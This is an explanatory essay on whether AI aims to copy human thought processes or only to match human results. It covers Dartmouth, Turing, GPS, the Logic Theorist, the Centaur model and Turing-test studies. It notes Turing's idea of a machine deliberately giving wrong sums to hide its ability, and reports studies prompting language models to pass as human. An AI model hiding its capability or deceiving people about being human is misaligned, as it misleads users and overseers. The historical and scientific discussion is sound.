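# Human-like intelligence and behaviour beyond human understanding: what AI designers have meant and what they have built

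## Two aims at the start of artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. It got its name in 1955 and had its founding meeting in the summer of 1956. Its founders had two aims. One was to reproduce human thinking in a machine, partly to find out how it works. The other was to build machines that do the same jobs by whatever means work. Researchers used the same words for both aims, and people still do. Someone who calls a system "human-like" today may be talking about how it works inside, how it comes across, or how well it performs.

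John McCarthy, the mathematician who named the field, held both aims. Nilsson (2012) reports in *John McCarthy* that McCarthy became intrigued by the idea of machines that could think like people after attending a 1948 symposium on the brain. He believed that researchers would have to learn far more about human intelligence before they could duplicate it, since people "understand human mental processes only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". Yet in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. He called using computers to understand human intelligence a related task, and added that AI need not confine itself to "biologically observable" methods.

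### The Dartmouth conjecture

In August 1955 McCarthy, an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people. Three others signed the proposal with him: Marvin Minsky, a young mathematician at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory.

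In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based the study on the conjecture that somebody could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, and they expected to make a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers.

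The meaning of the conjecture depends on the word "simulate", which can mean copying a process or reproducing a result. To copy the process of learning to read, a psychologist might describe, step by step, what goes on in a child who is learning, and a programmer might write a program that goes through the same steps. To reproduce the result, someone might describe just as precisely what a child who has learned can do, such as turn any printed sentence into speech, and the programmer might get a machine to do it by any method. Each project needs a precise description of a different thing, and a programmer can succeed at one while failing at the other.

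The proposal contains passages that favour each reading. Under the heading of automatic computers, McCarthy and his co-signatories observed that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a calculator simulate the machine. Getting the job done is what matters there. Under the heading of language, they speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, which is a claim about people. They also asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons to form concepts. Rochester's short autobiography mentions his work on simulating nerve nets, which used computers "to test theories in neurophysiology". Only the process reading makes sense there, because a model that gives the right output by the wrong process is a bad test of a theory of nerves.

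The working definition of the problem, however, is based on results. Nilsson quotes a sentence from the same proposal in which the task "for the present purpose" is to get a machine to act "in ways that would be called intelligent" if a person acted that way. This makes human behaviour the standard and leaves the method open. Minsky's well-known formula, which appears beside McCarthy's in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, also defines AI by results, as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The proposers therefore had a hope about process but defined the problem by results, and nothing in the text required them to choose between the two.

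The workshop did not settle the matter either. Participants came and went over the summer of 1956, and McCarthy later said that not much was accomplished. Nilsson quotes Hayes and Morgenstern's assessment that the workshop mattered because it brought together four people who went on to define the discipline: McCarthy, Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, the philosopher James Moor says the participants also wanted a framework for understanding human intelligence better.

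### Thinking that differs from ours

The British mathematician Alan Turing had already seen that a machine might achieve one aim without the other. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person through typed answers. Turing then raised the objection that the game may be unfair to the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but this would hardly show that he cannot think. Turing asked whether a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does".

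Turing called this objection a very strong one. He replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine manages to play the game well. His reply lets a good player count as intelligent, but it gives no way to recognise a machine that thinks in its own way and plays badly, and Turing did not claim that it did.

Minsky made more room for such machines. He and McCarthy both gave papers in November 1958 at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes, at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. In the passage of his lecture reproduced in *imitate or diverge?* (McCarty 2022), Minsky said that the goals of people designing thinking machines "are constantly changing in relation to our ever-increasing resources". He said that for some purposes one might agree with Turing and call a performance intelligent in a machine if it would be intelligent in a person, but that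 this ties the definition to some particular concept of human behaviour. He and his colleagues were looking for "new and better ways" of achieving performances that commanded their respect at the moment, and they expected to reshape their goals as they understood more.

The words "at the moment" matter because if a performance is called intelligent on account of the respect people have for it, it may lose that name once a machine does it routinely and everyone can see how. McCarty, a scholar of digital humanities, reads the lecture as a promising alternative to a field otherwise intent on imitation, and suspects that this openness did not last. He may underrate the engineers, since "new and better ways" of getting a result fairly describes what many of them wanted from the start. The standard for intelligence also moved as sceptics changed their objections. In the 1940s they denied that machines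 could have purposes, and in the 1950s that they could be intelligent. By the 1960s they allowed that machines might solve problems but insisted that they could never really learn.

That last observation belongs to Newell, who also left the fullest early account of how the two aims divided the people working on AI.

### Simulation versus engineering analysis

Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) presents the history of the field as a list of more than thirty disputes, each framed as a dichotomy. One of them, "simulation versus engineering analysis", is about whether researchers should make machines intelligent by simulating human intelligence or by analysing the task and programming a method based on that analysis. Newell dated the dispute from 1955 and gave no end date. He thought it was the only dispute dating from the start of the field that was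 purely internal to AI; the others separated AI from neighbouring fields.

Newell warned readers that he was "not just a participant but a partisan" in some of this history and that his dates were highly approximate. His side in this dispute is clear because he and Simon had built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve problems by the steps that people use.

People trying to understand human intelligence tended to favour simulation, while those who were primarily engineers tended to favour pure analysis of the task. A dispute over theorem-proving illustrates the difference, although Newell classed it under a related debate about rules of thumb. Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon had written a program called the Logic Theorist, which used such rules to search for proofs. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that performed much better, and argued that proper use of the results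 of mathematical logic could produce far better theorem-provers. Defenders of the Logic Theorist answered that its purpose had been to find how humans would solve such problems. Wang's success at proving theorems was irrelevant to that purpose.

The engineers liked to compare AI to aviation, where nobody builds a flying machine by simulating the flight of birds. The comparison correctly suggests that a function can have more than one mechanism, and that the one found in nature need not be the easiest to build. But anyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground without asking how closely it resembles a bird, whereas under McCarthy's and Minsky's definitions of AI, we have to look at human conduct to decide what counts as success. The comparison also has no force against researchers who want to know how people think. They gain little from a machine that gets the same answers in some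 other way, just as someone who studies birds learns little about them from an aeroplane.

The simulators also disagreed about what evidence they needed. By Newell's account, most thought casual observation and introspection were good enough, because they treated a human being as "a source of good ideas, not of detail". A few, usually people with strong ties to psychology, thought researchers should examine experimental data on how humans perform. A researcher who notices by introspection that she works backwards from the goal, and writes a program that does the same, has borrowed an idea. She has no evidence that people in general work this way, or that the program resembles them in any other respect. To get that evidence, she needs records of people at work that could contradict the program. Much of what was called simulation was therefore closer to engineering inspired by humans than to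 a science of the mind.

Still, Newell judged that the dispute never caused an important crisis or change of direction, but it left investigators with only a superficial grasp of how people with a different approach worked. Each found a niche and stayed there. He suspected that the choice of approach reflected attitudes as deep as those that lead one student to engineering and another to the social sciences. In many sciences, by contrast, he saw methods as neutral tools that anyone uses when a problem requires them. The only mixing he noticed was that, from the 1970s, more designers of AI systems used protocols, records of people working through a problem, even when they had no interest in psychology.

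Newell was an interested party, but his verdict fits the rest of the record. The founders shared a conference, a vocabulary and a definition of success, but they didn't agree on whether they were trying to explain the human mind or just taking it as proof that an intelligent machine could be built.

### Process, behaviour and ability

The confusion persists. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that people still use "human-like" and "human-level" interchangeably, although the two are logically independent: a system may reach the human level by means quite unlike ours, and a system organised along human lines may perform far below it. They reserve "human-like" for systems that think by comparable processes. Outward resemblance needs a term of its own, however, which makes three:

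- *Human-like process* is reaching an answer by steps comparable to those a person goes through.
- *Human-like behaviour* is outward conduct that resembles a person's, whatever produces it.
- *Human-level ability* is doing a task as well as people do, by any method.

Suppose a nine-year-old and a pocket calculator each add 34,957 and 70,764. The child writes one number under the other, starts at the right-hand column, recalls that seven and four make eleven, writes down a one and carries a one. She takes perhaps half a minute and sometimes forgets a carry. The calculator shows 105,721 at once. It is better at addition than humans are, and its behaviour is nothing like the child's.

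The calculator's method matches hers in rough outline, because its circuits also pass a carry from one place to the next. But nothing in the calculator corresponds to recalling a number fact, counting on fingers or losing one's place. A claim about human-like process is therefore incomplete without a stated level of detail at which the steps are supposed to match.

The sum comes from a specimen conversation Turing wrote for his game, in which the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and then answers 105621. Turing did not mention that this is wrong. It is exactly a hundred too low, which is the result of forgetting to carry into the hundreds column. Later in the paper he explained that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise unmask it. A machine could do this by working out the right sum, subtracting a hundred and waiting.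 Its behaviour would be human-like but its process would not, and it would be hiding an ability well above the human level. A psychologist might instead write a program that drops carries for the same reasons that children do. It would be poor at arithmetic and, if the psychologist was right about children, human-like in its process.

### Programs written by hand and programs produced by training

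The question about process is fairly easy to answer for a program that a person wrote, because that person chose the steps. In 1950, when a "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations for a living, Turing described how to make a machine mimic one. The programmer asks the person how he does a calculation and translates the answer into a table of instructions. The programmer can then identify the instruction for a particular step, such as carrying a digit in addition.

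A programmer can write every step of a program without foreseeing every result. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) granted that a computer does, "in a sense, only what it is told to do". But a programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can still write a rule for searching a large space of attempted solutions, without knowing what the search will find.

Writing a program by hand is also slow. Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate some sixty people might prepare a machine for his game in fifty years. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead. An action soon followed by a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and one followed by a reward signal more likely. In a small experiment, he taught a machine a few things this way, but he admitted that his method was too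 unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that each reward or punishment conveys very little information, so a child learning a poem through these signals alone would have to be punished many times.

Most of the AI systems people now argue about came from some kind of training, and discussing them requires four terms.

A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of rules that somebody wrote. Each of its simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes on a value computed from the total. In the most common form of training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The name comes from nerve cells, though the network only loosely resembles a brain. The Dartmouth list of topics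 already included "neuron nets".

A *language model* is a neural network that its makers train to predict text. Given the words so far, it computes the probability of each possible continuation. Its makers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

*Reinforcement learning*, which descends from Turing's reward signals, trains a system by rewarding results. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Because nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, the system may find steps that a human demonstrator would not have shown it.

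*Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. For example, a researcher might alter one part of a network and see how its answers change.

Addition shows why such research is needed. A network can be trained on a million sums and their answers until it adds correctly, without anyone writing an instruction to carry the one. Its weights may implement something like carrying, or some other procedure that gives the same totals. Its makers can inspect every weight, but they cannot tell which procedure it uses just by reading them, so they have to run experiments on the network.

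Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where one aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

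## Thinking by the same steps as a person

Anyone who claims that a program performs a task by a human-like process has to say which people it resembles and how closely its steps match theirs. Even a limited claim of this kind can be false. For example, if a model of a child's addition works from the right-hand column to the left, seeing her start from the left could refute it.

Researchers can't observe the steps of a person's thinking directly, so they have to infer them from their effects. Correct answers are poor evidence because any correct method produces them. Mistakes are better evidence, as are the time people take, the point at which they fail, and what they say while they work. Writing a program as a theory of human thinking and testing it against such records is called *cognitive simulation*.

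Newell, Shaw and Simon, who started this work, wanted a theory that would predict how well someone does on a problem and explain which processes produce the result (*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, 1958). The theory also had to predict side effects, such as the feeling of sudden insight, and show how behaviour changes when the problem or the solver changes.

### One student and the General Problem Solver

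The best-known attempt to meet that standard is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon described in *GPS, A Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). They readily acknowledged mixing the engineering aim with the psychological one and thought both gained from it.

GPS works with three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply a rule to an object. Each leads to the others. To transform expression A into expression B, the program compares them and, if it finds a difference, sets up the goal of reducing it. It then finds a rule to apply by consulting a *table of connections*, which shows which rules affect which kinds of difference. Often the rule only works on expressions of a different form, so the program compares the expression with that form, finds a new difference, and sets out to reduce it.

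Newell and Simon gave the everyday example of a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is one of distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent now has to deal with a repair shop. The procedure is general, and the table and the rules hold the information GPS needs about a particular subject, such as logic or cars.

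To find out whether people work this way, they gave an engineering student a problem in symbolic logic and asked him to think aloud. He had to turn (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P), using a sheet of twelve rules for rewriting expressions. Here ⊃ means "if … then", ~ means "not" and · means "and", but he could treat the problem as a puzzle about strings of symbols. He told the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote down the result. The transcript of such a session is called a *thinking-aloud protocol*.

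Three of the rules matter here. Rule 6 replaces "if A then B" with "not A, or B", and works in reverse. Rule 7 takes out a term that two brackets share. Rule 8 keeps one side of an "and" and drops the other. The opening of the protocol and the program's *trace*, its record of its goals, run as follows.

| The student | The program |
|---|---|
| Thinks of using rule 8 to get rid of one side, then says he can't, because he would lose either the Q or the P | Applies rule 8 to get each side in turn, finds that a letter it needs has gone, and abandons both results |
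| Wants to get rid of the horseshoes, and asks for rule 6 on both sides so that he can try rule 7 | Sets up the goal of applying rule 7, and applies rule 6 to the left side and then to the right |
| Says that he can almost apply rule 7, but one R needs a tilde | Finds a difference in sign and sets up the goal of changing it |
| Says that he should have used rule 6 on the left side only, goes back, and does that | Applies rule 6 to the right side again, which turns it back into what it was |

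The program and the person consider the same rules in nearly the same order, and for the same reasons. Finding a proof would not have required the program to try rule 8 first or to get stuck on a missing tilde.

Newell and Simon nevertheless counted five mismatches of varying seriousness. The most revealing is in the last row, where the student and the program reach the same expression by different routes. GPS treats the wrong sign as one more difference and applies the rule that changes signs. The student says "should have". He apparently sees that using rule 6 in reverse would only undo what he has just done, and prefers to correct the original move. GPS can abandon a goal that leads nowhere, but it cannot look back at a step that worked and judge it a mistake, an ability most people would consider a large part of thinking.

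They also cautioned that they had compared the program with only one person on one problem, and that the program had many parts they could adjust. With enough adjustments, somebody could fit a program to almost any short transcript. Researchers could test the same program, unchanged, on another student, but a mismatch wouldn't necessarily count against the theory, because it allows different people to use different programs. Newell and colleagues had already accepted in 1958 that a program describes one individual in one class of situations. They expected other people's programs to be broadly similar, which is harder to test than a prediction of someone's next move.

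Some psychologists distrusted protocols altogether, as a return to introspection. The 1958 paper gives a good answer, which is that thinking aloud is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and differs from asking people for theories about their own minds. What can be inferred from the words about the processes behind them is a separate question. The experimenter can check exactly how the program's printed record relates to what the machine did, but nobody can do this for the student, who reports that he has found a rule without saying how he found it.

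### The Logic Theorist against Wang's program

Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, not to match a transcript of a person's reasoning, but they believed it could succeed only by using many of the methods people use. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each.

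The Logic Theorist's performance depended heavily on what it had proved before. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, but failed when the experimenters wiped its memory. When they restored a single earlier theorem as a hint, it proved 2.12 in fifteen minutes and three steps. Students of logic also do better when they can build on intermediate results, and Newell and colleagues offered this similarity as evidence of a human-like process. The evidence is fairly weak, since we would expect something similar from any program that reuses its own results.

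Their main argument was that a mechanism sufficient to produce the behaviour is strong evidence for a theory if the rival theories have no such mechanism. This was their reply to the standard caution that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". The only rival they could specify was a blind search through all possible proofs, which would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. It seemed to follow that anything able to prove these theorems in reasonable time must search selectively, using rules of thumb (*heuristics*) as people do.

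Hao Wang's program, described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), works backwards from a theorem without guessing. It can do this because it uses a way of writing proofs, begun by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, in which no step is more complex than the conclusion. The program finds the first logical connective, removes it by the one rule that fits, and repeats until only single letters remain.

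Wang's program can prove Theorem 2.45 in a few steps. The theorem states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang writes the assumption, "not (P or Q)", to the left of an arrow and the conclusion, "not P", to the right. A formula loses its "not" when it crosses the arrow, so "P or Q" moves to the right and P moves to the left. The program then splits "P or Q" into P and Q. P is now on both sides of the arrow, which proves the theorem. If no letter had appeared on both sides, the program would have had a counterexample.

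The Logic Theorist took twelve minutes to prove theorem 2.45, while Wang's program took about three seconds. The Logic Theorist gave up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes, but Wang's program proved it in about six seconds. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of which it spent reading input and printing output. The two programs ran on different computers, which may explain part of the difference in speed but hardly explains the Logic Theorist's failures. Wang rightly complained that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm.

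People may still think like the Logic Theorist, but its success was no longer evidence of that once a very different method had proved theorems better. Simon and Newell largely conceded this in *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as it stood in 1970. They wrote that programs like the Logic Theorist explain human problem solving only to the extent that they use the same processes as people, and that the evidence that they do had been slender. They compared the situation to a magic trick, where a spectator can predict that the magician will pull a rabbit out of the hat without knowing how it got there.

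Simon and Newell also said that such programs should leave out any process that people are known to be unable to perform, such as very rapid arithmetic. The researcher should then collect detailed data on people solving the same problems and revise the program to fit the data better.

The rule is sensible but limited. It excludes a blind search through millions of proofs, but it doesn't obviously exclude Wang's method, since anyone with a pencil can carry out the proof of theorem 2.45 in three lines. Beginners don't solve logic problems that way because nobody has taught them to, but a logician who has studied Gentzen may well do so. Wang's program is therefore a bad model of the engineering student but might be quite a good model of a logician, at least on short problems. Because the rule excludes only methods people cannot use, we need data on what people actually do to choose among the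 many that remain.

### Same answers and same steps

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. The Logic Theorist and Wang's program are weakly equivalent on the theorems both can prove, if any valid proof counts as the same output, but they are far from strongly equivalent. Human-like process, as defined above, is strong equivalence with a person at a chosen level of detail.

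Timing is one way to test whether a program thinks by the same steps as a person. Suppose two programs report whether a name is on a list. One checks the names one after another, while the other goes straight to the place where the name would be. They always give the same answer, but the first takes longer as the list grows and the second hardly does. A psychologist who finds that people slow down steadily with longer lists has some reason to prefer the first program as a model of how people do the task. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a program that works differently could be designed to slow down too. The more measurements a model has to fit, the less likely it is to fit them all while using different steps from a person.

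In *Vision* (1982), David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical machinery carries out the procedure. GPS and the student have nothing in common at the level of machinery, and nobody expected them to. The claim about GPS concerns procedure, so it can't be refuted by pointing out that a computer has no neurons, or supported by showing only that the program gets the right answers.

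Simon and Newell saw why it is hard to work out the steps of people's thinking by watching them. People adapt to their tasks, and to the extent that they do, their behaviour depends on what the task demands and reveals very little about how their minds work. If a game has one sensible way to win, sensible players will play that way however their minds work. We learn what people's limits are only when a task pushes them that far.

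Simon and Newell thought they knew the main limits on human thinking. People do one thing at a time, and each elementary step takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and putting a new symbol into long-term memory takes five or ten seconds. They noted that a system without these limits might solve problems in quite different ways. Their list turned out to be a useful test for a kind of model developed after both had died.

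### Centaur, a model trained on ten million choices

In 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues, a group led from the Helmholtz Center in Munich, published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took a language model and trained it to predict what people choose in psychology experiments, instead of writing down the steps of human thought.

They first assembled a dataset, Psych-101, from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote every session as plain text. The text of one session, for example, describes the task, which is to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and then lists each choice and the points it won. In other experiments, people take memory tests, weigh up gambles, or learn which cards predict rain.

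The language model was the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Binz and colleagues added new weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only those. They scored the model only on the participants' responses, so that it learned to predict choices and not the wording of instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor. They called the result Centaur.

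They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the specialised models about 57. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, strikingly close to the specialised models, which embody decades of psychological theory.

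In that test, Centaur is given a participant's real choices so far and predicts the next one. Binz and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the model continued from its own choices. In a slot-machine task, it won about as much as people do (54.12 points on average, against 52.78) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another study, where participants had predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur correctly predicted the human moves 64 per cent of the time and the artificial ones 35 per cent.

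Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in experiments that differed from those in its training data. Psych-101 contains a task about spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets instead. It did well on a game with three options, although the games it was trained on had either two options or more than three. It also predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, a subject the researchers had kept out of the training data.

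Two further results concern response times and brain activity, which might seem closer to the process of thinking. People tend to take longer over choices that are harder to predict, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty tracked response times better than the other models' did. They also used the numbers inside Centaur to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the treasure task, and these predictions were consistently better than ones based on Llama. But a large network contains a great many numbers, and a statistical procedure can find combinations of them that rise and fall with brain activity. This would show that the network and the brain contain some of the same information, but the order of operations could still be completely different.

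### Prediction without explanation

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praised Centaur's dataset but argued that nobody had tested the model severely and that the most basic constraints on human cognition don't apply to it. O'Grady (2025) reported the results of tests by Bowers's team in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could be induced to give reaction times of one millisecond.

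The digit result is more telling than the reaction times. A person has to hold the digits in memory, but for Centaur they remain in the text it is processing, so nothing forces it to forget them. Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits, but the training evidently taught the model how people perform on lists of ordinary length without giving it anything like a short-term memory. A reaction time of one millisecond is only a number the model has produced, not a measure of how long its own computation took. Still, anyone who wanted to use the model in place of people would need to know that it might produce such numbers.

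Other critics asked what information Centaur uses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text of the four tasks on which it predicted people best. They tested it with the instructions deleted, with the instructions replaced by an order always to choose the letter J, and with everything deleted except the sequence of past choices. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses, and doesn't really understand the task.

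The condition with only past choices is strong evidence that such cues account for much of Centaur's performance. The results in the other two conditions are easier to explain in other ways. In one, the remaining text still described each trial and its pay-off, so a careful reader could often work out the task. In the other, the text included an order to choose J that the participants had never seen, so a model whose job is to predict their choices does better by ignoring it. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it does use the context. Habits of repetition also cannot fully explain why the model still earns a human score when it generates its own sequence of choices.

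A deeper difficulty is that a participant at the slot machines is trying to win points, while Centaur was trained to predict which button the participant would press. In Marr's terms, the two differ in what they compute, whether or not they also differ in how they compute it. A model that predicts people's choices well might reproduce their reasoning, but it might equally have learned many regularities in what people tend to press.

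In the treasure task, for example, the player's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and the treasure is at this second stage. Some people plan with these odds in mind, while others just repeat whatever choice led to treasure last time. Centaur produces both patterns, and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to those seen in people. But it had learned from records of people doing this task, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone evaluating a fine-tuned model in experiments must look carefully at its training data.

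The match in behaviour doesn't show whether Centaur plans ahead or has only learned what people who plan ahead tend to choose. Somebody would have to examine the network itself to find out.

Pirolli (2025) concludes in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Bowers made the same point to O'Grady by comparing an analogue clock with a digital one. The two can keep the same time, but someone who took one apart would learn nothing about how the other works.

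### "Decoys" and the case for Centaur

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, extend the criticism to AI systems in general. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they and their colleagues offer a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic project could complete it. They infer that the systems companies build in the short run are "at best decoys", and that people who mistake them for minds get an impoverished picture of human thinking.

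The word "decoy" is apt, because a wooden duck has to resemble a real one only in the ways that ducks notice from the air. The proof provides weaker support. Results of this kind normally concern the hardest cases in a class of problems, but human behaviour is one particular case, and a learning system may be able to exploit its regularities. The proof also covers human-level ability, which is separate from process and which people can test directly.

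The argument about process doesn't need the proof, however, because it holds whether or not human-like cognition is tractable. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of minds. They remind readers that "prediction is not explanation", and that performing a task is different from having the capacity the task was meant to measure. Psychologists use digit lists to measure memory because people have to remember the digits, but a system that can look them up performs the task without having that capacity.

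Binz and colleagues have a reasonable defence, but it depends on claiming less. According to Pirolli, they originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition and toned this down for publication. In the published paper, they call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory. O'Grady reports Binz's view that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. The inner process may not matter for trying out experiments. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is useful to chemists as a simulator. But such a simulator has to be reliable in new conditions, which is why Centaur's recall of 256 digits is a problem.

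Binz and colleagues gave a worked example of the second purpose. In an experiment from an earlier study, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this explanation into a formal model and measured how well it fit the choices. On their scale, where lower is better, the formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

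The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the simple model missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. So people were not switching strictly from one rule to the other. When the researchers replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules, the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and a person could still read the model. Centaur helped the researchers see how much behaviour was left to explain and where to look for it, although it did not explain that behaviour itself.

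*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) studies how people understand computer code and presents the refinement method as a way to get more accurate explanatory models. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), whose title uses Pylyshyn's first name, disputes that Centaur is general at all. The paper defines a Centaur experiment as a text that begins with instructions and grows as the model's responses are added to it. People don't need someone to turn a situation into such a text before they can think about it.

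*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes several successors. Some add survey answers or social media posts to the training data. One group trained a model by reinforcement learning to predict risky choices, and found that the reasoning it wrote out beforehand affected its accuracy. Another project, GeCCo, has a language model write candidate theories as short, readable programs, an approach Newell and Simon would have recognised. These programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best models that psychologists had written by hand. Each program at least specifies definite steps. A good fit to people's choices doesn't show that people take those steps, any more than it did for the Logic Theorist, but psychologists can read the steps and design an experiment to test whether people take them.

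## Behaving like a person and performing as well as a person

Testing a machine for human-like behaviour or human-level ability requires only its results. Whether it uses a human-like process is harder to establish because the process has to be inferred. But behaviour and ability need different tests, and a machine can pass one while failing the other badly.

### The imitation game and its modern versions

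In the game Turing proposed, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing's criterion compares two error rates and has no fixed pass mark. People often quote one anyway, because Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly treats that figure as a separate forecast. If men turned out to be bad at passing for women, a machine could meet the criterion while fooling fairly few interrogators.

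Modern researchers usually drop the man and the woman and ask the interrogator to tell a person from a machine. In the simplest version, the interrogator talks to one partner and says which it is. *Who are you?* describes a game of this kind in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes. They were right 68 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a machine. The players could compare the partner only with their own idea of how people talk. They could also go wrong by expecting too many machines or too few.

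Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave each interrogator a split screen, with a real person on one side and a machine on the other. After five minutes the interrogator chose the one that seemed human. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not reveal which side was the machine.

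The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them recent news and the rules of the game. In some rounds they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

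| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers | Wins in 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

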